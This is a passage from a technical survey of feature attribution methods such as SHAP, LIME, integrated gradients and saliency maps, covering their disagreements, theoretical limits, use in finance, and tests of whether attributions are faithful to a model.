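The choice can decide whether a feature gets any credit. Suppose a model refuses applicants who missed a payment last year (output 1) and accepts everyone else (output 0). It does not use the applicant's district. Half of past applicants missed a payment, and half live in the north of the city. Of those in the north, 90 percent missed a payment. For an applicant who lives in the north and missed a payment, the scores must add up to 0.5, the difference between the model's output of 1 and the average output of 0.5.

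| | Filled in independently | Filled in by correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Output with neither feature known | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Output with only the missed payment known | 1 | 1 |
| Output with only the district known | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Output with both known | 1 | 1 |
| **Score of the missed payment** | **0.5** | **0.3** |
| **Score of the district** | **0** | **0.2** |

The only difference is in the third row. When the missed-payment feature is absent, knowing that the applicant lives in the north makes a refusal more likely, although the model does not use the district. The district's score in the second column is therefore (0.4 + 0)/2 = 0.2.

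Mukund Sundararajan, one of the inventors of integrated gradients, and Amir Najmi objected in 2020 that filling in absent features by correlation can give credit to features a model ignores. Despite appearances, this doesn't strictly breach the null player property, because the district contributes to the game that SHAP defines. They preferred to replace absent features with values from one explicit baseline, as in the flood alarm example.

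More worryingly, filling in by correlation can hide discrimination. If everyone in the north had missed a payment and nobody else had, the missed payment and the district would each score 0.25. They would still score 0.25 if the lender switched to a model that refused people purely for living in the north, so an official checking for discrimination couldn't use the scores to tell the two models apart. The scores also depend on which columns are in the data. Without the district column, the missed payment would score 0.5 for the same model and the same applicant.

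Filling in features independently makes the two models easy to tell apart, because all the credit goes to whichever feature the model uses. But it requires running the model on people from the north with a clean record, who don't exist in this data. LIME has the same weakness when it runs a model on altered photographs. A vendor could change the scores by changing the model's outputs for impossible applicants, without changing the decision for any real one.

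I. Elizabeth Kumar and colleagues argued in 2020 that both versions have mathematical problems and that fixing them requires further assumptions, for example about which features cause which. They also doubted that Shapley values explain what people want explained. For the narrower purpose of showing what a model computes, independent filling seems better, because a feature the model doesn't use always scores 0. Filling in by correlation suits someone who wants to know which groups of people are being refused, although a table of refusal rates by district would show that more directly. Readers can't tell from a chart labelled only "SHAP values" which version the software used.

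### Irrelevant features that outrank relevant ones

Another line of criticism comes from researchers who define an explanation logically, as a minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction regardless of the other features. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one such set and irrelevant otherwise. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) examined whether Shapley values can give credit to irrelevant features, give none to relevant ones, or rank an irrelevant feature above a relevant one.

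They can do all three, as an example from *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) shows. A model has two features, each 0 or 1, and the following outputs:

| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The input to explain is (1, 1), with an output of 1. Setting feature 1 to 1 guarantees this output, so feature 2 is irrelevant. If all four inputs are equally likely, the average output is 0.75. Knowing only feature 1 gives 1, and knowing only feature 2 gives (1.5 + 1)/2 = 1.25. The scores are

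φ₁ = ½ × (1 − 0.75) + ½ × (1 − 1.25) = 0,

φ₂ = ½ × (1.25 − 0.75) + ½ × (1 − 1) = 0.25.

Feature 1 determines the prediction but scores 0, and the irrelevant feature gets all the credit. Feature 1 scores 0 because it raises the expected output when added first and lowers it by the same amount when added second. The method of filling in absent features does not cause this, because the two features are independent here and both methods give the same result.

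Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) proved in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* that yes-or-no models with such misleading scores exist for any number of features above two or three, so the problem is not confined to tiny models. They conclude that Shapley values are a poor foundation for attribution and warn that people in high-risk settings could end up examining the wrong features.

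The proof shows that such models exist, but it gives less information about how often training produces one. It assumes that every combination of inputs is equally likely, which is far from true of loan applications. *The Explanation Game* (2025) describes building the examples by starting with a decision tree in which the influential features are obvious, then choosing the values at its leaves so that those features score 0. Finding the same pattern in models that banks use would be much stronger evidence against SHAP.

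A defender of SHAP can also reply that the scores measure something different from logical relevance. They divide the step from 0.75 to 1 among the features, while the logical definition concerns what is enough to guarantee an output of 1. Logical relevance is also crude in its own way, since it doesn't distinguish a feature that could change the prediction only in one very unusual combination from one that nearly always decides it. This is a good defence of the arithmetic but a weaker one of the bar charts that SHAP software draws, because a reader who sees a bar of length zero will naturally conclude that the feature didn't matter.

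Létoffé and colleagues try to combine the two approaches with corrected SHAP scores, which keep Shapley's formula but replace the expected prediction with a game derived from the logical definition. In the simplest such game, a group of features gets 1 if fixing their values guarantees the prediction, and 0 otherwise. In the example above, feature 1 scores 1 and feature 2 scores 0. For the flood alarm with both sensors at 1, either reading guarantees the prediction on its own, so each sensor still gets 1/2.

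In this simple game, the corrected scores always add up to 1, whatever the size of the prediction, and are never negative, so they can't show that a feature pushed the output down. Checking a guarantee is also much harder than estimating an average, because it means ruling out every exception, although Létoffé and colleagues describe a version that works from a sample of the model's behaviour.

When the output is a number, the user must also choose a tolerance, the largest change that still counts as the same prediction. With a tolerance of 0 in the two-feature example, the scores are 1 and 0. With a tolerance of 0.5, an output of 1.5 counts as unchanged, so fixing feature 2 alone is also enough to keep the prediction the same, and the scores become 1/2 and 1/2.

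### SHAP in finance

Banks and insurers use SHAP despite these objections. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports on a survey of 118 firms run by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, another UK regulator. Three quarters of the firms used AI, and 64 percent of those used SHAP. Only general rankings of feature importance were more common, at 72 percent.

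The most likely reason is the kind of model that these firms use. Gradient boosting accounted for 32 percent of all reported uses of AI, against 10 percent for transformers, the next most common type. A gradient-boosted model usually adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. Its output jumps at certain thresholds of an applicant's income and is flat everywhere else, so the gradient with respect to income is almost always 0 and is useless as an explanation. Integrated gradients and saliency maps therefore don't help, while TreeSHAP quickly gives exact and repeatable scores.

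SHAP also suits the tables of data that financial firms use. Each column is a named feature, such as income or missed payments, so nobody has to divide the input into features, as they would with a photograph. The scores for one customer add up to the gap between that customer's predicted risk and the average, so an analyst can account for all of it. Averaging the sizes of the scores over many customers ranks the features for the model as a whole. KernelSHAP only needs to query a model, so firms can use it on models bought from vendors, which made up a third of the uses in the survey. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025) summarises guidance for insurance supervisors that lists Shapley values, along with LIME, as a possible condition for using complex models.

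These tools are widely used, but many firms still don't fully understand their models. Of the firms using AI, 81 percent had some explainability method. Yet among firms using or planning to use AI, 46 percent reported only a "partial understanding" of the technology, and 34 percent reported a complete one. The Bank of England attributes this largely to third-party models.

The models are also changing. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that a newer survey by the same regulators drew responses from 196 firms, 86 percent of which used AI. Generative AI, which produces text and other content, made up 56 percent of the systems they reported. TreeSHAP doesn't apply to these systems, and before using KernelSHAP someone would have to divide the prompt into parts and reduce the answer to a single number. Third parties supplied 53 percent of the systems that firms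 classed as highly material, up from 35 percent in 2024, so firms may be able to examine many of their most important models only by querying them.

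## Why the methods disagree and what their scores cannot show

The flood alarm computes min(1, x₁ + x₂). When both of its sensors read 1, the main attribution methods give each sensor a score from 0 to 1/2.

| Method | Score of each sensor | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | How fast would the output change if this reading moved slightly? |
| Occlusion | 0 | How far would the output fall if only this sensor read 0? |
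| LIME, weights by closeness | 0.2 | Which slope fits best if combinations close to tonight's count for more? |
| LIME, equal weights | 0.5 | Over all four on-off combinations, how much higher is the average output with this sensor on? |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0) | 1/2 | How much of the rise since a dry evening belongs to this sensor if both readings rose together? |
| Shapley value, baseline (0, 0) | 1/2 | How much does this sensor add, averaged over both orders of firing? |
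| Shapley value, baseline (0, 1) | 0 | How much does it add if the second sensor had already fired? |

Each score is correct for the question beside it, but misleading when someone reads it as the answer to a different question. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* traces many of the known failures of these methods to unstated choices. An engineer deciding whether to remove the first sensor permanently needs to know how many floods the alarm would miss without it over the years, which no score for a single evening can show.

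### Disagreement on real models

Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial firms for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Twenty-two of them almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all thought the raw scores could not be compared across methods, so they looked at the top features, their order and their signs. One recalled a refused loan where bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

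Krishna and colleagues then measured the disagreement. One of their models was a neural network that used seven features to predict whether COMPAS, a commercial tool, would rate a defendant as likely to reoffend. Plain gradients agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed closely with integrated gradients, but the two groups agreed little with each other. Ten of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated rankings for some defendants, so features near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. Agreement looked higher when measured by the overlap between top-five lists, but any two lists of five drawn from seven features must share at least three.

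Disagreement was worse for a network that sorted news by topic. For most pairs of methods, fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words held the same rank in both lists. For photographs, disagreement depended on the size of the features. The rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored whole regions, but 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels.

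In a second study, 25 researchers and practitioners saw pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network and said which they would rely on if the two disagreed. They picked KernelSHAP in 67 percent of the disagreements that involved it, and gradient times input in 7 percent. Their usual reasons were that a method had a better theory or a newer paper, that an explanation matched their intuition, or that LIME and SHAP are the methods to use for tabular data. None of these reasons involves checking the model, and choosing by intuition favors plausibility over faithfulness. Of the 14 participants who had encountered disagreements in their own work, seven used a personal rule of thumb, five had no way to resolve them, and only two suggested measuring faithfulness.

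Some later measurements are more reassuring. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) compared DeepLIFT with GradientSHAP, a gradient-based approximation of SHAP, on a model that analyzes sleep recordings. The two methods largely agreed on which channels mattered most, perhaps because both compare the input with a reference. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) replaced exact ages with a few age ranges and found that this hardly changed the rankings from SHAP and LIME, and changed them less than rerunning LIME with a new random seed did.

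SHAP can also rank features differently when it is run again on the same prediction. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) ran KernelSHAP five times on the same predictions and identified the feature with the largest average score for each prediction. On two datasets, that feature came first in about 96 to 97 percent of the runs. On a third, a set of credit records, it came first in only 70 percent, or 80 percent with a better sample of background data. The scores changed very little, but when several features have almost equal scores, a tiny change can reorder them.

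*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that different methods agree about it. This would reduce some confusion for users, but methods can agree and still be wrong, and the training changes the model that people wanted to understand. *Why do explanations fail?* (2024) describes work that instead treats disagreement as a sign of uncertainty about parts of an explanation. It also warns that a developer acting in bad faith can pick whichever explanation makes an unfair decision look reasonable.

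### Linear models of different neighbourhoods

Much of the disagreement has a simple source. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, prove that eight popular methods all fit a linear model to the original one in some neighbourhood of the input and report its coefficients. In symbols, each method finds the linear model g that minimises the average of

loss(f, g, x, ξ)

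over random alterations ξ of the input x. The methods differ in how they alter the input and in what the loss compares.

| Methods | How they alter the input | What the linear model must match |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, SmoothGrad | Add random noise (for the gradient, vanishingly little) | The model's slope |
| C-LIME, a variant of LIME | Add random noise | The model's output |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | Scale all the features down towards zero | The model's slope |
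| Occlusion, LIME, KernelSHAP | Switch features off | The model's output |

The gradient and integrated gradients give the flood sensors different scores because only integrated gradients evaluates the model at readings low enough to change the alarm's output.

This account also explains the two groups that Krishna and colleagues found. For a linear model, the methods that add noise recover the coefficients, while the others recover each coefficient multiplied by its input. The small-change scores and removal scores of the investor's two holdings differ in the same way. Part of the measured disagreement is therefore only a difference in units.

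The rest is harder to remove. Han and colleagues prove in a "no free lunch" theorem that however well a linear explanation fits one neighbourhood, its worst error in some other neighbourhood is at least d, the smallest worst-case error that any linear model could achieve over all inputs. For the flood alarm, with readings between 0 and 1 and errors measured as gaps in the output, d is 1/4. LIME's equal-weights surrogate achieves this minimum, with an error of exactly 1/4 for every on-off combination of the sensors, and every other linear model has a larger error on some input.

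Which method is best therefore depends on the neighbourhood chosen. In a test on a network that predicts life expectancy, LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient times input were best at identifying unimportant features when the test replaced features with zero. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad were best when it added noise to them instead. *AGOP-IxG* (2026), a benchmark for tabular data, likewise found that no method was best in every setting.

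Han and colleagues recommend choosing a method that would recover the model exactly if the model were as simple as the explanation. By this rule, noise-based methods suit continuous features, and methods that switch features off suit yes-or-no features. None of the eight methods suits features with several discrete values, such as a number of missed payments. The theory also doesn't cover Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation or DeepLIFT, because they don't approximate the model in this way.

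### The impossibility theorem

Naming the neighbourhood is not enough if the score also depends on what the model does outside it. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, consider someone who sees a feature's score and wants to know how the output would behave if that feature changed by up to δ. Their theorem has four premises:

- **Completeness.** The scores add up to the prediction minus the average prediction over the baseline.
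- **Linearity.** If the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, then each feature gets the score it would have if its own function were the whole model.
- **A distant baseline.** The feature varies continuously, and at least part of the baseline lies outside the range x ± δ.
- **A rich class of models.** Whatever the model does inside that range, the class contains models that do the same there and continue outside it in straight pieces of any slope. Neural networks built from ReLUs meet this condition at moderate sizes.

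SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy the first two premises. Now take any two behaviours inside the range, such as "rising" and "falling", and any rule for telling them apart from the scores. The theorem says that

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1,

where specificity and sensitivity are the rule's guaranteed chances of being right about a model of the first kind and a model of the second kind. Tossing a coin achieves 1/2 + 1/2, so no rule can promise to do better than guessing.

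A small example shows how the proof works. A lender's model estimates the chance that an applicant will repay from income, in tens of thousands of dollars. The applicant earns 5, the baseline is 0, and the range of interest runs from 4 to 6. Two possible models have the following outputs, with straight lines between the points:

| Income | 0 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
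| Model B | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

By completeness, income's score is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 in both models. If the lender adds separate functions of other features, linearity keeps the score at 0.2. But a slightly higher income would help the applicant under model A and hurt them under model B. Given a score of 0.2, a rule that answers "rising" with probability h is right with probability h about model A and 1 − h about model B, so the two probabilities add up to 1. The general proof applies the same argument to any two behaviours, by changing the models outside the range until their scores match.

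The theorem is about guarantees, so it leaves open whether SHAP works for most of the models that people train. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for a simple family of curves, a·xⁿ − x with a drawn at random, the sign of a complete and linear score gives the wrong direction at least a quarter of the time, under a condition on the baseline. They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested how well the methods could tell whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost every test. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tables, but no method did well on images. The image tests were about single pixels, which people rarely act on, so the results for tables matter more.

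One reply is to restrict the class of models. Suppose an official knows that the output of the lender's model moves in only one direction as income rises, but doesn't know which direction. This rules out Model B, and a positive score for an income above the baseline shows that the output rises with income. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) examines the general question of how much an explanation tells a user about a model beyond what the prediction already revealed. Common explanations add nothing under weak assumptions about the model, but they become informative if the user can assume that the model is simple or robust. An authority could ask a vendor to guarantee such a property, but it would then rely on the guarantee as much as on the scores.

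Another reply is to ask the model directly. To find out whether the output responds to a feature, Bilodeau and colleagues run the model at n random values of that feature near the input. If the output can change at most L times as fast as the feature, the chance of detecting a response of size ε within a distance δ is

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five runs give a 92 percent chance. The number of runs needed rises steeply when features change together, and Bilodeau and colleagues estimate roughly 20,000 for ten pixels of a watermark. But for an official with one question about one applicant, a few direct queries take less computation than SHAP and are easier to interpret.

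The theorem doesn't apply to methods that are not complete, such as gradients and LIME, but this doesn't make them reliable. The gradient provably detects whether a model responds to a sufficiently small change, but few loan applicants want to know about changes that small.

### Causes in the world and changes to the decision

A large score for a feature doesn't mean that the feature causes the outcome in the world. Suppose a river gauge reads the water level plus a push from the wind, and a separate meter measures that push. The best model of the water level subtracts the wind meter's reading from the gauge's. If the gauge reads 5 and the wind meter reads 2, the model correctly outputs 3, and with a baseline of zero the scores are 5 and −2. These scores are faithful because the model uses the wind reading. But a forecaster who concluded that wind prevents floods would be wrong, since the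 model uses that reading only to correct the gauge.

Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists gradients, LRP, LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients among the methods that give nonzero scores even to suppressors that have no statistical association with the outcome. *Feature salience* (2026) makes a similar criticism, arguing that a feature's score depends more on its salience than on its usefulness for the task. The paper applies this to a famous example that many people took as evidence that heatmaps reveal what a model has learned. In a model that told cars from horses, LRP highlighted a photographer's watermark, which was associated with one of the two classes. If the paper is right, LRP might have highlighted such a conspicuous watermark even if it had not been useful for the task.

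Equally accurate models trained on the same data can give different attribution scores, which suggests that the scores do not reveal causes in the world. *Signal or noise?* compared networks that classify heart recordings and differed only in their random starting point. Their attribution maps had an average correlation of 0.52. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) reports that models of different types can make the same predictions but have different SHAP explanations.

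*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that some of this disagreement is unavoidable when features are correlated. Suppose one model relies more on income and an equally good one relies more on savings. A ranking that stays the same for both models must be wrong about one of them, unless it leaves income and savings unranked. A regulator who wants to know what causes defaults therefore can't get the answer by explaining one lender's model, however accurate it is.

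A high score also doesn't mean that changing the feature would change the decision. Integrated gradients gives each flood sensor a score of 1/2, but the alarm still sounds if only one of them is switched off. For someone who wants a different decision, a counterfactual explanation is more useful, because it describes a small change to the input that would reverse the model's output. But it describes only the model. An applicant who moves to another district to get a loan may also end up with a different rent and job, which the model also uses as inputs.

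Babic and Cohen (2024) argue in a law review that the prevailing explanations often cannot guide people's actions, reveal the actual reasons for a decision or support moral and legal judgements about it.

### Whether an explanation can reveal a wrong decision

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) examines whether an explanation can show that a decision was wrong. It distinguishes two standards for a correct decision. Under the stricter one, a lender's decision is correct if it matches what would happen, so that people who would repay get loans. Under the other, the correct decision is to approve the loan when p(x), the true probability that someone with features x would repay, exceeds a threshold. The lender doesn't know p(x), so it uses a model's estimate, p̂(x).

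An explanation depends only on p̂ and the input, so it would be the same whether or not the applicant would repay. To find an error with it, the applicant needs to know something about how p should behave. For instance, asking for a larger loan should not make approval more likely. If LIME gives the loan amount a positive coefficient, the explanation contradicts this rule. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that if LIME's surrogate fits well enough, such a contradiction means the model's estimate is wrong somewhere near the applicant. The decision about the applicant may still be right.

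Their counterexample has a single feature x between 0 and 1. The true probability is p(x) = x, the threshold is 0.5, and the model estimates 2x when x is below 0.5 and 2 − 2x otherwise. At x = 0.6, LIME fits the model perfectly and finds a slope of −2, although the true slope is 1. The approval is still correct, because the model's estimate of 0.8 and the true probability of 0.6 both exceed 0.5.

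Counterfactual explanations have the same weakness. In this example, the model refuses someone at x = 0.2 and would approve someone at x = 0.26. The approval is the mistake, so the apparent inconsistency between the two decisions doesn't help the person at 0.2.

Freiesleben and colleagues found a similar case in real data. A decision tree trained on German credit records refused an applicant who asked for 1,344 but would have approved the same person for 1,382. The combination is absurd, but it doesn't show which of the two answers is wrong. The case is also extreme, because the researchers chose the refused applicant with the closest counterfactual and let the tree grow without limit, which made it less accurate than a much smaller tree (68 percent against 73 percent).

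The argument is convincing for LIME and counterfactuals but weaker for Anchors, the third method in the paper. An anchor is a set of conditions under which the model almost always gives the same decision. Freiesleben and colleagues compare it with a rule that people know to be correct, such as "applicants with large savings should get the loan", and again conclude that a conflict shows only an error somewhere nearby. But in their counterexample, the rule doesn't cover the person in question. If a correct rule does cover an applicant whom the model refused, the rule is enough to prove the refusal wrong without the anchor.

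Their theorems don't cover SHAP, integrated gradients or heatmaps, but they believe the conclusion extends to other methods. It very probably does, because these methods also use the model and its inputs but not the true outcome.

They propose three other kinds of evidence for overturning a decision. One is disagreement among equally good models. If 30 out of 100 such models approve an applicant and 70 refuse, at least 30 percent of them are wrong, whichever answer is correct. This shows that chance played a part in the decision, but the lender's refusal may still be right, so the evidence falls short in much the same way as LIME's. An error in the applicant's record is stronger evidence. If the lender stored the wrong income and the model approves the applicant with the right one, the lender must either reverse the decision or doubt its model. The third kind is information that the model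 did not use, such as early drafts from a student whose work software has flagged for cheating.

Attributions can help people find such evidence. If a missed payment has a high score, the applicant knows which record to check first.

Attribution scores may also help when the complaint is about how the lender decided, which Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately set aside. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) uses a broader definition, under which a decision is contestable if people get enough information to demand that the decision maker revoke it. If the law forbids a lender to use an applicant's district, a model that uses it is open to challenge even when its prediction is right. A nonzero SHAP score for the district would be evidence that the model uses it, as long as the software fills in absent features independently of the present ones.

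## Testing whether an attribution reflects the model

An attribution score is evidence about a model only if the method that produced it reflects the model, and there is usually no correct answer to check the score against. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that if we knew which inputs mattered to a network, we would not need to estimate their importance.

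Researchers test attributions indirectly, by altering the network, the input or the training data and checking whether the scores fit what happens. Users' ratings of heatmaps and agreement with an expert's markings can't replace these tests, because they measure plausibility, and a network can reach a doctor's diagnosis by reading a watermark. Checking that the scores add up doesn't help much either, because methods with completeness pass automatically, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes.

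### Randomising the network's weights

A network's weights hold everything it learned in training, so a heatmap that stays the same when random numbers replace the weights can't be showing what the network learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) turned this idea into a test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They compute the map for an image, randomise the layer nearest the output, and continue layer by layer towards the input until the whole network is random. After each step they recompute the map and compare it with the original, using rank correlation and structural similarity (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

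Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed when parts of the network were randomized. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed, since their maps stayed the same however much of the network was random. The crowd workers who compared two networks in the original Grad-CAM paper saw maps from the two methods that failed, so their ratings may have depended little on what the networks had learned.

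Integrated gradients and gradient times input still showed the outline of a junco, a small bird, after several blocks of layers had been randomized. But the signs of the scores were scrambled, and the signed rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers changed. With black as the zero point, both methods give black pixels a score of 0 even when the weights are random, so the map of a white digit on a black background always looks like the digit.

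In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on randomly shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95 percent of the training set. Such a network can only guess on new images, yet guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of the digit. An edge detector, which uses no network, also produced pictures much like some of the saliency maps.

*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the weight test and found that every method that leaves the gradients unmodified responded to random weights. Other researchers dispute what passing or failing the test means.

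Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that a trained network and a random one can produce similar maps because of the test images. A handwritten digit is the only object in its picture, so even a random network may respond mostly to the digit, and both maps could be correct. They built tasks in which the two networks should rely on different parts of the image. In one, each image showed two objects side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the first determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed this test because it highlighted both objects for the random network but only the espresso for the trained one.

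Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, show that pure noise does very well on the test. For two patches A and B of the maps, SSIM contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances within each patch, σ_AB is their covariance, and C is a small constant. Unrelated noise has a covariance of 0, so the factor is close to 0 and the maps count as very different. A method can therefore pass because its maps are noisy, which is a known fault of plain gradients.

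Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should stay partly the same when the top layers are randomised, because the lower layers are still intact. If those lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above them can't respond to it either, so the map should leave the lake blank both before and after. They also found that guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation, which do poorly on the randomisation test, clearly beat plain gradients and integrated gradients when the test was to blur parts of the image and observe the output.

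Neither criticism denies that a map must depend on the network to explain it. But how much a map changes is a poor basis for ranking methods, and passing the test establishes very little. Researchers still sometimes read more into a pass. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) ran the test on its own maps and took the low similarity to suggest that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees", but noise would also have produced low similarity.

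### Deleting and inserting inputs

A deletion test replaces an image's pixels, for instance with grey, starting with the highest-scoring ones, and records the network's output as more pixels disappear. If the ranking is faithful, the output should fall quickly. An insertion test starts from an all-grey image and restores the highest-scoring pixels first, so a faithful ranking should make the output rise quickly. The result of each test is the area under the curve of output against the number of pixels replaced or restored.

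Neither test can distinguish good scores from bad ones for the flood alarm. When both sensors are at 1, switching them off one at a time gives outputs of 1, 1 and 0, whichever is switched off first, so any scores would get the same result. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* makes a related objection, that the test counts the first sensor switched off as useless because the output hasn't changed.

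In a deletion test, the choice of replacement pixels matters as much as the choice of baseline does for the attribution itself. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) ran deletion tests on more than 15 attribution methods with over 2,000 photographs. The ranking of the methods changed considerably when they used different replacements, such as zeros, average values, noise and shuffled patches.

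They prove that this happens even for linear models. For example, the investor's two holdings return $1.05 and $10 for every dollar. Setting the first to zero loses more money because it is 100 times as large, so the test favours methods that rank it higher, such as occlusion, gradient times input and integrated gradients. Adding a random amount between $0 and $1 to a holding instead changes the result by about $0.53 on average for the first and $5 for the second. The test then favours plain gradients and SmoothGrad, so the researcher's choice of replacement partly determines which method does best.

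Insertion tests ranked methods more consistently than deletion tests across 11 replacements and 14,000 explanations, but Picard and colleagues think this consistency is misleading. Insertion starts from an image unlike anything in the training data, and 80 percent of its score comes from images that are still far from natural. It may mostly reward methods that restore images resembling the training data fastest. In deletion, 80 percent of the score comes from images that still resemble real ones.

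None of the usual replacements removes information without making the image strange. For most of them, the network assigned a class with high confidence to an image made only of the replacement. Picard and colleagues instead generate an image for each network that leaves its second-to-last layer at zero. This improves the trade-off, but each network is then tested with a different replacement.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes adapting the model to removal tests, which delete parts of the input. It considers these tests valid only if the model was trained on incomplete inputs or its developers otherwise prepared it for them. Developers can do this, but someone testing a vendor's finished model usually can't.

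### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues deal with unnatural images by training a new network on them. Their test, called ROAR (remove and retrain), has four steps:

1. Use an attribution method to rank the pixels of every image in the training and test sets.
2. Replace the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of the pixels with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered images. They trained five for each method and level of removal.
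4. Measure accuracy on the altered test images. A better ranking should produce a larger fall.

An experiment that removed pixels at random shows why retraining matters. A standard network classified 76.68 percent of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly, but only 0.5 percent once 90 percent of the pixels were removed. A network retrained on such images reached 63.53 percent, so the remaining pixels still held most of the useful information. Most of the original drop came from the images being unlike those the first network was trained on, but a deletion test without retraining would have counted it as evidence that the removed pixels were important.

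On all three photograph collections in the study, removing the pixels ranked highest by the best-known methods (plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation) reduced the model's accuracy no more than removing random pixels. An edge filter did at least as well as these methods. SmoothGrad was also no better than random, although it locates objects well. Two variants of SmoothGrad did far better, one that squares each noisy map before averaging and one that takes the variance of the maps. Hooker and colleagues could not fully explain the improvement.

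These findings are weaker evidence against the attributions than they seem, because the retrained network is not the one that produced them. If an engineer removes one of two redundant flood sensors and designs a new alarm around the other, the new alarm will work as well as the old one. By this test, the first sensor would appear not to matter, even if the old alarm had relied on it alone. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every redundant input has been removed, so they test several levels of removal. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) adds that retraining measures which inputs matter to a model's accuracy in general. Retraining therefore gives little insight into why a lender's model refused a particular applicant.

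The smoothness of the map also affects the result. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran the test on small photographs. With integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and a version of SHAP for neural networks, accuracy held up until 70 percent of the pixels had been removed. Grad-CAM did much better. The researchers suspected that its smooth maps gave it an advantage. When they smoothed the maps from their own method, that method's result rose to about Grad-CAM's level. A new network can fill the gaps left by a speckled map from neighbouring pixels, which is harder when a smooth map removes whole patches. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) warns against ranking methods by this test alone and recommends reporting each map's roughness alongside its score.

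### Planting a known cue

The most direct approach is to create a correct answer. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* does this with photographs of birds:

1. Take pictures of two similar species and assign new labels by coin toss, so that nothing in the pictures predicts them.
2. Add a cue, such as a watermark, a blur or a shift in colour, to every picture with the positive label.
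3. Train a network and keep it only if it is right on more than 95 percent of new pictures. A network that ignored the cue would have practically no chance of this.
4. Add up the absolute scores inside the region that the cue can occupy, as a share of the total for the whole picture.

The share of attribution inside the region containing the cue should be close to 100 percent, because the network has no other information to use. Of 100 networks, 70 learned the cue well enough to be used in a comparison of gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP. No method was reliably right. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69 percent of its attribution inside the region, which covered 40 percent of the picture. A random map would have placed 40 percent there.

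SHAP also did much better on some cues than on others. The methods often identified a watermark when it was present but missed the importance of its absence, even though a network can base a "negative" prediction on that absence. Making the cue more visible didn't consistently raise its share, except for SHAP with watermarks.

The measure is a little harsh. Suppose the cue covers 5 percent of the picture and each of its pixels scores ten times as much as a pixel elsewhere. Anyone would notice the cue, yet its share of the total score is only 0.5/(0.5 + 0.95), or about 34 percent. Even so, a share of 69 percent for a cue that covers 40 percent of the picture is a weak result.

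A similar experiment on beer reviews tested attention weights. The researchers again assigned labels at random, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in reviews labeled negative. The model was right more than 97 percent of the time, so it must have been using the articles. But the articles received only 8.6 percent of the attention, close to their 7.9 percent share of the words.

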